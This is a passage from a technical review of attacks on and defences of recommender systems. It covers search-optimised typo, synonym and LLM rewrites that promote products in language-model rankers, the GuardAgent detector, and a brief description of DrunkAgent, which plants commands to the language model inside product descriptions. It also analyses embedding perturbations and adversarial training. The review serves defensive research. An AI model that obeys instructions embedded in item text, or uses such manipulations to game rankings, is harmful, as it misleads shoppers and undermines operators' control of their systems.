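| AMR | 549.0 | 497.1 | 529.2 | 542.6 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 514.7 | 540.1 | 549.7 |

Books chosen at random should rank about halfway down on average, so ranks near 550 suggest that the lists contained about 1,100 books, not the full 10,000. This also fits the promoted books' share of top-20 places before the attack, which was between 9% and 11%, since 100 promoted books would make up 9% of a list of 1,100. If the lists were that short, the attack on HybridMF moved the average promoted book from the middle of the list to about a third of the way down. The promoted books' share of top-20 places rose from 11% to 56%.

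The predicted rating behind this change rose only from 4.26 to 4.40 stars, so many books must have nearly the same predicted rating.

The altered text affected some recommenders much more than others. Oh and colleagues suggest that FDSA was affected least because its predictions depend mainly on item IDs. AMR, which trains on perturbed features, was affected somewhat more, but the promoted books appeared no more often in its top 20.

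The method changed the text substantially, rewriting descriptions of up to 100 words and inserting phrases of praise, and some of the results contained invented facts. The rewrites were often believable, but less so than the originals. Five people each judged 20 sets of three descriptions and picked the most realistic in each. They chose the attack's version 32 times and a plain GPT-2 version 9 times, which leaves 59 for the original.

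### Changing a few words in a title

Zhang and colleagues made much smaller edits. They picked 10% of the products in three Amazon categories, changed only the titles, and measured the share of users who had a given product in their top 50. For RecFormer, the share changed as follows:

| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise words added at random | −14% | −15% | 0% |
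| Rewritten by ChatGPT to attract buyers | +4% | +27% | +25% |
| Punctuation inserted by search | +303% | +261% | +183% |
| Typos inserted by search | +427% | +365% | +264% |
| Synonyms chosen by search | +448% | +520% | +409% |
| Words that fit the context, chosen by search | +386% | +490% | +216% |

These are relative changes from a low base. In the largest case, the average product went from appearing in 0.46% of users' lists to 2.84%. The ranker's overall NDCG@10 barely changed, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack. Fake profiles, which Zhang and colleagues tried for comparison, had almost no effect on exposure.

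By contrast, word swaps had little effect in Oh and colleagues' experiment. But those swaps came from attacks on a separate classifier that predicted whether a rating would be above average, while Zhang and colleagues searched for swaps using the ranker itself. The weak effect therefore doesn't show that the book recommenders could withstand a few well-chosen swaps.

### Persuasive wording or real fragility?

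A ranker that scores items higher when their text is more appealing may be working correctly, because people click on appealing titles and a model trained on their choices should learn that. This differs from the fragility seen in the panda picture, where the output changes although nothing relevant to a person has changed.

The typos help to tell these apart. Hardly any buyer would find a misspelt title more attractive, yet RecFormer showed products with computed typos to between 3.6 and 5.3 times as many users. Praise words did nothing useful, and titles written to attract buyers did little. The amount of change doesn't explain the difference either, since ChatGPT's titles kept fewer of the original words than the synonym search did in all three categories. The successful edits all came from searches against the model. This resembles the gap between computed and random perturbations of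 embeddings, and is good evidence that RecFormer has a similar weakness. Random typos and synonyms, in the same numbers as the computed ones, would make a stricter control.

The rewritten book descriptions are harder to interpret. If highly rated books tend to have boastful descriptions, a recommender that has learned this has found a real pattern, which a seller can exploit by boasting. The weakness would then be reliance on a cue that is too easy to fake, rather than sensitivity to imperceptible changes. But GPT-4's rewrites had little effect without the ranking objective, so good copywriting alone wasn't enough. The trained writer must have found cues that these particular recommenders weighted too heavily. It may have exploited both weaknesses, and the experiment can't separate them.

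The models in these experiments are also old or small. P5 dates from 2022, and RecFormer, TALLRec and CoLLM from 2023. Oh and colleagues encoded the text with a compact model, MiniLM. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus as systems in industrial use, but none of these experiments attacked them. A larger model may be better at recognising misspelt words, which would weaken the typo attack, but it may also pick up more of the cues that a fluent rewrite can imitate. Only tests on the newer models can show which effect is larger.

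### When the attacker doesn't know the prompt

Zhao and colleagues object that earlier attacks assumed access to the model or its prompt, which companies keep secret. Their attacker sees 20% of the interactions and can send the recommender a limited number of queries. She uses these to infer a likely prompt and train a surrogate, a one-billion-parameter Llama model. She then rewrites the titles of the promoted items in the style of items that the surrogate often recommends, and adds fake users equal to 2% of the real ones. The target, a three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, trains on the altered data, so the attack combines poisoning with altered text.

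They promoted five of the least popular items in each dataset. The last column below is the chance that a random list of 50 items contains a given item.

| Dataset | Items | Hit ratio at 50 before | After | Random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 54,542 | 0.032% | 0.093% | 0.092% |
| Steam (games) | 32,094 | 0.084% | 0.164% | 0.156% |
| Goodreads (books) | 4,058 | 0% | 0.066% | 1.23% |

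The attack raised exposure to about chance level on two datasets and left it far below chance on the third. If the hit ratio counts users who saw any of the five items, chance level is five times as high and the result is weaker still. For top-10 lists on Beauty, the reported rise from 0.0105% to 0.0405% is an increase from about 4 users to about 16, out of 40,226. Zhao and colleagues correctly describe this as an improvement of about 3.9 times, but it's hard to draw conclusions from so few people. On Goodreads, inserting punctuation without any fake users gave the same hit ratio at 50 as the full method.

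They conclude that minor changes to text are not enough to influence such recommenders. This seems to conflict with the RecFormer results, but this study targeted a different model, which had trained on the altered titles, and promoted the least popular items. With hit ratios this low, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect. The study suggests that hiding the prompt doesn't stop an attacker from trying. It gives little evidence about small perturbations, since its main result combines new titles with fake purchases. In the one example they print, the new title for an eyebrow pencil also adds a claim about how long the product lasts, which gives a buyer new information.

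### Detecting altered text

Zhang and colleagues propose that the shop rewrite item titles before passing them to the ranker, and report that this helps somewhat. Other defences try to detect altered text. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) uses a language model that keeps a written list of detection rules. During training, the model compares genuine and altered titles and revises the rules after every few mistakes. To judge a new title, it applies the rules and looks up three similar labelled examples.

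They tested it on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp, with the four kinds of search used against RecFormer as well as added praise and ChatGPT rewrites:

| Detector | Altered titles caught, Amazon | False alarms, Amazon | Altered titles caught, Yelp | False alarms, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
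| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

The perplexity threshold fails almost completely, which is unsurprising because genuine titles are already hard to predict. GuardAgent's F1 score, which combines the share of altered titles it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, is 0.92 on Amazon and 0.81 on Yelp. GuardAgent has the most trouble with single-word substitutions, which can look like normal variation between titles.

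Half of the test titles were altered, but the share in a real shop would presumably be much lower. If 100 titles in 100,000 were altered, the Amazon rates would give 88 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for important decisions, but at these rates reviewers would spend most of their time on innocent sellers.

The definition of an altered title is also a problem. The test included only attacks that raised a product's exposure, so a ChatGPT rewrite counted as malicious if the product rose, while a similar rewrite that had no effect was left out. Many honest sellers use such tools to write their titles, and it may be impossible to tell these from an attacker's by the text alone.

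GuardAgent also caught every example of DrunkAgent, an attack absent from its training. DrunkAgent puts commands to the language model into a product description, and it succeeds when the model treats that text as instructions instead of data. The example printed in the paper is full of capitals and exclamation marks, so the perfect result is weak evidence that GuardAgent would catch subtler unfamiliar attacks.

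### Ordinary noise

Language models also write explanations of recommendations, and these can change even without an attacker. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters a user's history and asked why a particular product suited that user. They then added random purchases, shuffled the order, mixed in other categories or deleted details, and asked again. They evaluated 20 users from a synthetic dataset of 100 users and 200 products. Because they did not alter item text or choose changes to do harm, the experiment measures tolerance of noise rather than resistance to attack.

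The similarity score for the two explanations runs from 0 to 1 and combines shared words, keywords, phrasing and length. The average was about 0.51, and the models ranged from 0.49 to 0.53, with the largest model scoring highest. Two explanations that give the same reason in different words would also lose points, so a score near 0.5 doesn't mean that half the explanations were wrong.

The amount of noise made almost no difference. The mildest changes gave an average of 0.533 and the most severe 0.524, while shuffling a fifth of the history gave 0.529 and shuffling all of it gave 0.521. If noise caused most of the inconsistency, more noise should have increased it substantially. Language models often word the same answer differently each time, which may account for much of the gap between 0.51 and 1. Comparing two explanations of the same unaltered history would show how much of the inconsistency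 comes from noise, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison.

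## Whether depth is the cause

Recommenders without a deep network are also fragile, which is evidence that recommenders did not inherit the weakness from deep networks. Matrix factorisation (MF) has no hidden layers and scores items with a single inner product, yet computed changes to its embeddings cut NDCG by as much as 78%. Depth is therefore not necessary for this kind of fragility. Shallow image classifiers share the weakness, which had already hinted at this.

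The MF result can't show whether depth makes the problem worse, because MF has no hidden layers, which might amplify or dampen a small change. The result also doesn't cover weaknesses that come from a misled image network or language model.

### Five other explanations

| Explanation | Why small changes do harm | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| High dimension and near-linear scoring | Many tiny shifts in the harmful direction add up | Computed changes outdo random ones by more as embeddings get longer, with or without hidden layers |
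| Overfitting | The embedding tables hold more numbers than the data can determine | More data or a stronger penalty reduces the damage, even at the same embedding length |
| Sparse data | Users and items with few interactions get unreliable embeddings | The damage falls mostly on those users and items |
| Sharp minima | Training ends at parameters around which the loss rises steeply | Of two equally accurate models, the one with flatter surroundings loses less |
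| Message passing | A graph model builds each embedding from its neighbours' embeddings, so a local change spreads | Graph models are more fragile than MF, and more so with more rounds of passing |

These explanations can all be true at once. For example, sparse data make overfitting easier, and overfitting may lead to a sharp minimum. Only the message-passing explanation involves layers.

### Embedding size

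He and colleagues trained MF with embeddings of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 entries. Adversarial training, which the next section covers, improved the hit ratio at every size, but less for short embeddings. They infer that robustness "is not a serious issue" for a small model but becomes important for large ones that overfit easily.

The size of the model relative to its training data makes overfitting plausible. With 64 entries per embedding, the Gowalla model has 6.8 million parameters and 1.25 million check-ins to learn them from, or about 5.5 parameters per check-in. With 4 entries, it has about one parameter for every three check-ins. A shallow model can be very large because its embedding tables grow with every user and item.

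However, this experiment measured accuracy without any perturbation. A model with 4 entries may be too simple to fit the data well. If so, any method that reduces overfitting will help little, whether or not the model is fragile. A more direct test would be to perturb all five models. If the weakness comes from dimension, the computed change should shift a score about twice as far as a typical random change at 4 entries and about eight times as far at 64.

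Even that test would not separate the effect of dimension from that of overfitting, because longer embeddings increase both. One would also have to keep the length at 64 and vary the amount of data or the penalty on large embeddings.

### Sparse data

The three datasets that He and colleagues perturbed fit the sparsity explanation. Density is the share of possible user-item pairs that appear in the data as interactions.

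| Dataset | NDCG@100 lost at ε = 0.5 | Density | Model numbers per interaction | Items in catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 9.5% | 0.27% | 2.8 | 9,916 |
| Yelp | 22.1% | 0.11% | 4.5 | 25,815 |
| Gowalla | 26.3% | 0.04% | 5.5 | 52,400 |

The damage rises as density falls, but it also rises with the number of parameters per interaction and with the size of the catalogue. A larger catalogue has more items competing for the same hundred places, so a small shift may push out more of the relevant ones. Three datasets are too few to separate these effects.

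In their work on multi-step perturbations, Anelli and colleagues varied density by making ten smaller versions of MovieLens 1M, removing users and films with fewer than k interactions, with k running from 10 to 100. PGD reduced NDCG by 43.79% on a version with density 0.0507 and by 28.90% on one with density 0.1387. They suggest that in denser data users and items depend more on one another, which makes the model steadier.

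The subsets differed in size as well as density. The full dataset has about 22.4 million user-film pairs and one million ratings. A subset can't contain more ratings than the full set, so one with a density of 0.1387 has at most 7.2 million pairs, less than a third of the original. Anelli and colleagues also plot the damage against size and "shape", the number of users per item, and find that it rises with both. But the plots for density, size and shape use the same subsets, so they may all reflect the same effect.

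The finding about shape doesn't hold between datasets. MovieLens has 1.6 users per item and Last.fm has 0.09, yet a single-step perturbation reduced NDCG by 18% on MovieLens and 40% on Last.fm. The findings about density and size do fit this comparison, since Last.fm is sparser and has more user-item pairs.

Removing the least active users may also make the remaining embeddings longer, because each one receives more training updates. A fixed ε would then be a smaller change relative to an embedding's length. To isolate the effect of density, one could keep the same users and items, delete interactions at random, and set ε as a share of each embedding's length.

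Sparse data alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the weakness. Anelli and colleagues fitted a line to damage against density, and its slope was −96.10 for the ordinary model but −3.65 for an adversarially trained model on the same subsets, so density hardly mattered for the latter. Sparse data may make ordinary training more likely to end at fragile parameters, but a different training method can apparently avoid most of that effect.

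### Sharp minima

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, explain the fragility by the shape of the loss around the trained parameters. They start from the worst loss within a distance ρ of the parameters Θ and split it in two:

max L(Θ + Δ) = L(Θ) + R(Θ), where ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ

L is the BPR loss, and R is the sharpness, or how much the loss can rise within that distance. For example, two models with a single parameter x might have losses 0.1x² and 2x², which both reach their minimum of zero at x = 0. If x shifts by 0.5, the first loss rises to 0.025 and the second to 0.5, so the second minimum is 20 times as sharp. Ordinary training doesn't favour either minimum, but training against the worst nearby loss favours the flatter one.

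For small ρ, Chen and colleagues approximate the loss by a straight line, which gives

R(Θ) ≈ ρ · ‖∇L(Θ)‖

The maximising Δ is then the normalised gradient step from the embedding experiments. At an exact minimum, as in the example, the gradient and this estimate are both zero, so the curvature determines the sharpness. In practice, training stops before reaching an exact minimum, so both the gradient and the curvature can affect the sharpness.

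Chen and colleagues use a known bound to connect sharpness with accuracy on new data. The expected loss is at most the worst training loss within distance ρ of the parameters Θ, plus a term that grows with ‖Θ‖²/ρ². The bound assumes independent training examples, which is doubtful for BPR triplets because they share users and items.

For evidence, Chen and colleagues moved trained MF models along a random direction and plotted the loss. It rose more steeply after ordinary BPR training than after adversarial training on all four datasets. But random changes do little harm, so the relevant plot would follow the worst direction. They also report the models' accuracy, but not how much it drops under computed perturbations.

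Attributing MF's fragility to its sharp minimum is nearly circular, because R is by definition the damage that the worst perturbation does to the training loss. The explanation becomes informative when sharpness is tied to something else, such as accuracy on new data or the training choices that produce sharp minima. Sharpness also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Nor are sharp minima peculiar to deep networks, since all the models in this study were MF.

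### Where an autoencoder breaks

Evidence from a model with a hidden layer comes from Yuan, Yao and Benatallah (2018), in *Adversarial Collaborative Auto-encoder for Top-N Recommendation*. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Here the input y is a list with a 1 for each item the user has interacted with and a 0 for every other item, and the reconstructed values serve as scores:

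scores = W₂ · σ(W₁y + p + b₁) + b₂

The encoder weights W₁ and the user's embedding p produce a short hidden vector, and the decoder weights W₂ turn it into one score per item. The terms b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Yuan and colleagues perturbed one part at a time and checked whether the held-out item ranked in the top five against 200 randomly chosen items:

| Perturbed part | MovieLens, random | MovieLens, computed | FilmTrust, random | FilmTrust, computed |
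|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5708 | 0.5708 | 0.8132 | 0.8132 |
| Encoder weights | 0.5704 | 0.5136 | 0.8125 | 0.8115 |
| Decoder weights | 0.5694 | 0.3200 | 0.8095 | 0.1904 |

Perturbing the decoder reduced the hit ratio by 44% on MovieLens and 77% on FilmTrust. Perturbing the encoder reduced it by 10% on MovieLens and 0.2% on FilmTrust. Perturbing the user embedding or the hidden vector had a negligible effect, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of values in each compared with the weight matrices.

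The most fragile part of the network, W₂, is also the part that most resembles MF. Each row of W₂ belongs to one item, and the item's score is the inner product of that row with the hidden vector, plus a constant. The last step is therefore in effect matrix factorisation, with the hidden vector in place of the user's embedding. A change to the encoder has to pass through the sigmoid first, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Yuan and colleagues also say the sigmoid is why encoder perturbations do less harm. In this network, which has only one hidden layer and is hardly deep, the extra layer seems to have dampened the perturbation. That need not hold for networks whose nonlinear functions don't squash their inputs.

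Yuan and colleagues removed the sigmoid from the encoder, which reduces the network to a linear model much like MF, and retrained it. On MovieLens, the linear version's hit ratio before adversarial training was 1.05% lower than the original network's. Adversarial training then improved it by 3.56%, compared with 4.55% for the original. They conclude that more nonlinear models benefit more from adversarial training. They did not report how perturbations affect the linear version, which would have shown whether the nonlinearity made the network more or less fragile.

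### Graph models and changed interactions

Graph recommenders treat users and items as points in a network and interactions as the links between them. LightGCN, a widely used example, starts with ordinary embeddings and repeatedly replaces each one with a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings:

eᵤ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ eᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ / √(dᵤ · dᵢ)

The sum runs over the items i that user u has interacted with, and d is the number of links a user or item has. LightGCN updates each item in the same way, from the users who have interacted with it. It then averages the embeddings from all rounds, including the starting ones, and scores a user-item pair by the inner product. It has no nonlinear functions, and with zero rounds it is exactly MF.

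A local change can matter because the weights favor films with few viewers. Suppose a user has watched four films with 25 viewers each, so that each film's weight is 1/√(4 · 25) = 0.1. She then clicks on an obscure film that has four viewers, counting her. Its weight is 1/√(5 · 4) = 0.22, while the weights of the others fall to 0.09, so the new click counts two and a half times as much as any of her earlier choices. In the next round, some of the change reaches other people who watched the same films.

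*On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023) tests an attack on this mechanism. The attacker adds or deletes a target user's interactions one at a time, each time choosing the change that most favours the promoted item, but cannot add that item itself. The trained model stays unchanged, so this is evasion rather than poisoning. When the attacker knew LightGCN's parameters, the attack reduced the item's rank number by an average of 89% on Last.fm data, 85% on Gowalla and 83% on Yelp. An 89% reduction would move an item from 100th place to about 11th. Random changes to the interactions had a much smaller effect.

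MF can't fail in this way. After training it uses only its stored embeddings, so new clicks have no effect until the next retraining. If a graph model reads current interactions, someone who can act through a user's account can alter its input. This architectural difference comes from reading the neighbours, and a single round is enough to create it, so it doesn't require depth.

The changes were also large. The default budget was 60% of the user's interactions, so a user with 20 recorded interactions could have 12 altered. A recommender should respond when more than half of someone's history changes. Random changes worked poorly, which suggests that the choice of interactions mattered as well as their number, but the main results don't show that recommenders are fragile to changes in one or two clicks.

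The study did not include MF, and all the models it did include used two rounds of message passing. For a defended model, the paper proves an upper limit on how far an embedding can shift, proportional to 1 for one round, 3.3 for two and 9 for three. The actual shifts could be much smaller and might not grow at all, so these limits don't prove that more rounds cause more damage.

### What poisoning experiments add

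Two recent studies compare different recommenders under poisoning with fake user profiles, not under small perturbations.

*When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared LightGCN with four recommenders that add a contrastive loss, which pulls together two altered versions of the same user or item and pushes different ones apart. This loss usually makes recommenders more tolerant of noise. When the researchers added fake users with randomly chosen interactions, the contrastive models largely kept their overall accuracy, but the promoted items gained more exposure than in plain LightGCN.

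They trace this to the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the embeddings vary along each independent direction. In plain LightGCN, a few directions account for most of the variation. Popular items and active users cluster together, and rarely chosen items lie far from them. The contrastive loss spreads the variation more evenly, which brings unpopular items closer to more users, so an attacker doesn't have to move them as far. On this account, the added weakness comes from the training objective, and extra depth isn't needed to explain it.

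Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, report a comparison that includes shallow models. For MovieLens 1M, they used an existing attack to create fake users designed against WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation. They then trained four recommenders on the same poisoned data. The hit ratio of the promoted films rose by 32% in WRMF, 16% in MF trained with BPR, 22% in LightGCN and 18% in SGL, which is LightGCN with a contrastive loss.

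The two graph models fall between the two shallow ones, so there is no sign that the graph models were generally easier to poison. However, the attack was tailored to WRMF, which puts WRMF at a disadvantage unrelated to its depth. SGL also did slightly better than plain LightGCN, the reverse of what Wang, Gao and colleagues found. This conflict may not mean much, because the attacks differed and this result comes from one dataset with five promoted films. It does suggest that the effect of a contrastive loss depends on how the attacker builds the profiles.

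### An experiment that would isolate depth

None of these studies compares shallow and deep recommenders under the same small perturbation with everything else held equal. He et al. had suitable models, including NeuMF, which adds hidden layers to MF, but they compared NeuMF's accuracy without perturbing it.

The experiment would need a series of models that differ only in their layers. NeuMF could have zero, one, two or four hidden layers on top of the same 64-entry embeddings. The added layers would barely change the model's size, since a layer that turns 128 numbers into 64 has 8,256 parameters and the Gowalla embeddings have 6.8 million. A separate series of LightGCN models, with zero to three rounds, would test message passing without nonlinearity. Comparing Yuan and colleagues' autoencoder with and without the sigmoid would test nonlinearity without changing the number of layers.

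All models should learn from the same data with the same loss and be about equally accurate before the perturbation. However, on Gowalla, NeuMF reached an NDCG@100 of 0.2138 and MF only 0.1878. Stopping NeuMF's training early would close the gap, but it might also make the model less overfitted and so less fragile for reasons unrelated to depth. It would be safer to save each model at several stages of training and compare the damage across the whole range of accuracies.

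Each perturbation should be a fixed share of the embedding's length, for instance 1%, 5% and 10%. This solves the rescaling problem for MF, because the perturbations then scale with the embeddings. The main comparison should perturb only the embeddings, because a deep model has weights that MF lacks, and perturbing those as well would give it more ways to fail.

A single gradient step may make a model with saturated sigmoids look more robust than it is, because the gradient can be a poor guide to the worst direction. Repeated steps, with the perturbation's total length checked after each one, would reduce this risk. Random perturbations of the same length and several training runs per model would show how much of any difference is noise.

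If depth contributes to the fragility, the damage should grow with the number of hidden layers once the models are matched in these ways. If high dimension and near-linear scoring explain most of the fragility, the damage should be similar across models, and changing the embedding length should matter more than adding layers. The autoencoder results give some reason to think hidden layers could even reduce the damage, but these results come from one small network on two film datasets.

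## Adversarial training and what it protects

Operators can try to make a recommender less fragile without knowing why it is fragile. Adversarial training computes harmful perturbations during training and adjusts the model so that they do less damage. Most versions for recommenders build on Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), which He and colleagues proposed in the same paper that measured the fragility of matrix factorisation (MF).

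### How APR works

APR starts from a model already trained with BPR, in this case for 1,000 epochs. An epoch uses as many triplets as there are recorded interactions. APR then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a triplet (u, i, j) and compute the perturbation that raises its loss fastest, with length ε for each of the three vectors. This is the normalised gradient step from the earlier experiments.
2. Compute the BPR loss twice, once at the current embeddings and once with the perturbation added, and sum the two, giving the perturbed loss the weight λ.
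3. Hold the perturbation fixed, move the embeddings a small step in the direction that lowers this sum, and discard the perturbation.

The goal is to solve

min over Θ of max over Δ, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(Θ) + λ · L(Θ + Δ)

where Θ stands for all the embeddings, Δ for the perturbation and L for the BPR loss. This is a minimax problem: Δ makes the loss as large as it can within the budget, and Θ makes that worst case as small as it can.

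The two-film example from earlier shows what the extra term adds. The user's vector is (1, 0), the liked film's is (0.6, 0.8) and the other film's is (0.4, 0.9). Ordinary BPR training would move the user's vector in the direction 0.45 · (0.2, −0.1) = (0.09, −0.045), mostly along the first coordinate. After a perturbation with ε = 0.1, the films differ only in the second coordinate, so the perturbed loss adds a push of about (0, −0.05). This extra push makes the user's scores depend more on the second coordinate.

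The extra term also increases the weight of pairs that BPR has almost stopped learning from. A pair with a margin of 3 has a training weight of only 0.05, but if the perturbation cuts the margin to 1, the perturbed loss gives the pair a weight of 0.27.

The budget ε sets how large a disturbance the model has to withstand, and λ sets how much weight training gives to withstanding it relative to ordinary accuracy. He and colleagues settled on ε = 0.5 and λ = 1. With ε below about 0.1, APR behaved much like BPR, and with ε above 1, accuracy dropped sharply. λ mattered less, since values between 1 and 1,000 gave similar results. They train with BPR first because they consider the perturbations useful only once the model starts to overfit.

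### Results on matrix factorisation

APR made the model more accurate even when it was tested without perturbation. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.2% across hit ratio and NDCG for lists of 50 and 100 items on three datasets. On Gowalla, NDCG@100 rose from 0.1878 to 0.2212, which also beat the 0.2138 of NeuMF, a deeper model. Longer training can't explain the gain, because another thousand epochs of BPR brought little improvement.

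The damage from computed perturbations also shrank:

| Dataset | Training | NDCG@100 lost at ε = 0.5 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | BPR | 22.1% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
| Yelp | APR | 4.7% | 12.5% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest | BPR | 9.5% | 25.1% | 55.7% |
| Pinterest | APR | 2.6% | 7.2% | 23.4% |
| Gowalla | BPR | 26.3% | 53.0% | 78.0% |
| Gowalla | APR | 2.9% | 13.2% | 29.2% |

The protection at ε = 2 is notable because training used perturbations only a quarter as large. But the model still lost between a quarter and a third of its accuracy at that level, so APR reduces the weakness without removing it.

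### Did the embeddings just get longer?

APR also made the embeddings longer. As He and colleagues explained, the perturbation has a fixed length, so a model can reduce its effect by lengthening the embeddings.

Doubling every vector in the two-film example makes all scores four times as large, so the order of the films stays the same and the margin rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The perturbation with ε = 0.1, which reversed the order before, now lowers the margin only to 0.37. The model looks far more robust without having learned anything.

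They reply that scaling up the embeddings would be a trivial solution and wouldn't improve accuracy on new data. Since accuracy did improve, they argue, APR must have changed the embeddings in a more meaningful way. This is a good answer to the suspicion that APR only lengthens the vectors, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in damage comes from the extra length. APR could have improved the ranking in one way and reduced the perturbation's effect in another.

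Longer vectors could explain a good part of APR's robustness in the table. On Gowalla, the APR model lost about as much at ε = 2 as the BPR model did at ε = 0.5. On Pinterest, APR at ε = 2 lost roughly as much as BPR at ε = 1. The results would look broadly similar if APR had only made the vectors four times as long on Gowalla and twice as long on Pinterest. But the graph of the Gowalla norms runs from 500 to 2,500, and fourfold growth would need most of that range, so length alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

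A simple test would measure that part by multiplying all the APR model's embeddings by a constant so that their average length matches the BPR model's, which leaves every ranking unchanged, and then perturbing both models with the same ε. Any remaining advantage would come from the arrangement of the vectors. He and colleagues report no such test.

Whether extra vector length protects against a perturbation depends on what the perturbation represents. Rounding errors of a fixed size do less harm to longer vectors. Shifts from retraining may grow with the vectors, in which case the extra length would not help.

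### More than one step

APR trains only against perturbations computed in one step, so a model might learn to resist these and still fail against stronger ones. In their multi-step experiments, Anelli and colleagues also perturbed APR-trained models. The PGD column shows averages over different numbers of steps.

| Dataset | Training | NDCG@10 before | After one step | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
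| Last.fm | BPR | 0.2033 | 0.1216 | 0.0100 |
| Last.fm | APR | 0.2421 | 0.2147 | 0.1030 |
| MovieLens 1M | BPR | 0.0447 | 0.0368 | 0.0172 |
| MovieLens 1M | APR | 0.0462 | 0.0419 | 0.0231 |

On Last.fm, the APR model was more accurate after one perturbation step than the BPR model was without any. PGD still reduced APR's NDCG by 57%, compared with 95% for BPR. Most of APR's loss came early, with NDCG at 0.1448 after 20 steps, 0.1154 after 30 and 0.1106 after 50. On MovieLens, APR helped much less against PGD, which reduced NDCG by 50% for APR and 62% for BPR.

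The PGD perturbation may again be several times longer than the single-step one, so the 57% figure can't show whether APR fails against better directions or only against longer perturbations. The embedding norms also complicate the comparison, because training included no penalty on large embeddings and APR could have lengthened them.

Anelli and colleagues attribute the partial protection to APR's design, which targets single-step perturbations. Training on multi-step perturbations is the obvious remedy, but every further step needs another gradient. Even the single-step version is slower than ordinary training. Tang and colleagues found that an epoch of their similar method took about three times as long as one without perturbations.

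### Popular items gain the most

In *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) examined APR's effects beyond accuracy and found that it can strengthen popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items even more often than people choose them.

The cause is how BPR forms its triplets. It draws the liked item from the recorded interactions, where popular items are common, but draws the other item uniformly from the whole catalogue. In the Amazon data, the most popular fifth of the products account for 57% of interactions. Out of 100 triplets, about 57 therefore pull a popular product towards a user and about 20 push one away. For the remaining products, the figures are about 43 and 80. If all triplets had the same weight, popular products would gain steadily at the expense of the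 rest.

Under BPR this process soon weakens. After a few epochs, more than 85% of the Amazon triplets had a training weight below 0.01. APR restarts it, because pairs that are safely ranked at the trained embeddings may not be after the perturbation. Even after 100 epochs of APR, fewer than 10% of the triplets had a weight below 0.1 in the perturbed loss. The renewed training signal makes the model more robust but also favours popular items.

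The effect on lists of 50 items was clear on Amazon and slight on MovieLens 100K:

| Measure | Amazon, BPR | Amazon, APR | MovieLens, BPR | MovieLens, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@50 | 0.0656 | 0.0687 | 0.1222 | 0.1260 |
| Share of catalogue recommended to anyone | 99.4% | 90.6% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Share of each list outside the most popular fifth | 35.4% | 28.3% | 28.9% | 28.4% |
| Average number of ratings per recommended item | 106.6 | 131.3 | 176.6 | 177.3 |

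Anelli and colleagues suggest that sparse data make the problem worse, since Amazon was the sparser dataset, but with only two datasets this is a guess. They also tuned ε separately for each dataset, trying values from 0.001 to 1, so a smaller ε on MovieLens could have produced the same contrast.

The multi-step experiments show the same effect, but larger. On Last.fm, before any perturbation, users' top-ten lists together contained 6,220 different items with BPR and 3,847 with APR. On MovieLens 1M, which is much denser than the Amazon data, the number fell from 2,247 with BPR to 1,486 with APR. Both drops exceed a third, so the effect doesn't seem to require sparse data.

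Some of the accuracy gains may also come from favouring popular items. The held-out items come from the same skewed records, so a model that leans towards popular items may score better without predicting individual tastes any better. Reporting the hit ratio separately for popular and unpopular held-out items would show how much of the 11.2% comes from this effect.

### A budget for each user, and a test against fake profiles

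Operators worry more about fake profiles than about shifted embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also helps against fake profiles. They argue that this kind of poisoning works mainly by shifting the learned embeddings, so a model that tolerates such shifts should tolerate poisoning.

They support this with a theorem about a very simple recommender. It has one item, which each user either likes or dislikes. The vectors of users who like it cluster around one point, those of users who dislike it cluster around the opposite point, and the item's vector starts as an average of them all, with the signs for dislikes reversed. The model predicts "like" when the inner product is positive. Zhang and colleagues prove that after some ordinary training, one epoch of adversarial training leaves a lower probability of error than another ordinary epoch would. This also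 holds when fake users with bounded vectors have joined the data. The proof needs tight clusters and an ε below a limit, which is

min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖) / (η · λ)

where u is the user's vector, ū the centre of the cluster and η the learning rate. They also derive upper and lower bounds on how much an epoch reduces the error, and both rise with ε as long as it stays below the limit.

The comparison with ordinary training favours APR for a reason that has little to do with perturbations. As ε approaches zero, the combined loss becomes 1 + λ times the ordinary loss, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. The same factor appears in the bounds, multiplied by

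1 / (1 − ηλε / ‖u‖)

With η = 0.05, λ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a user vector of length 2, the factor 1 + λ doubles the quantity that controls the bounds, while the part that depends on ε adds 1.3%. A fairer theorem would compare APR with BPR at twice the learning rate. A thousand extra epochs of BPR did not improve MF much, which suggests that the perturbations matter in practice, but the theorem gives little evidence of this. For the same numbers, the theorem's limit on ε would be 40 if ū is at least as long as u, whereas MF's accuracy collapsed once ε exceeded 1.

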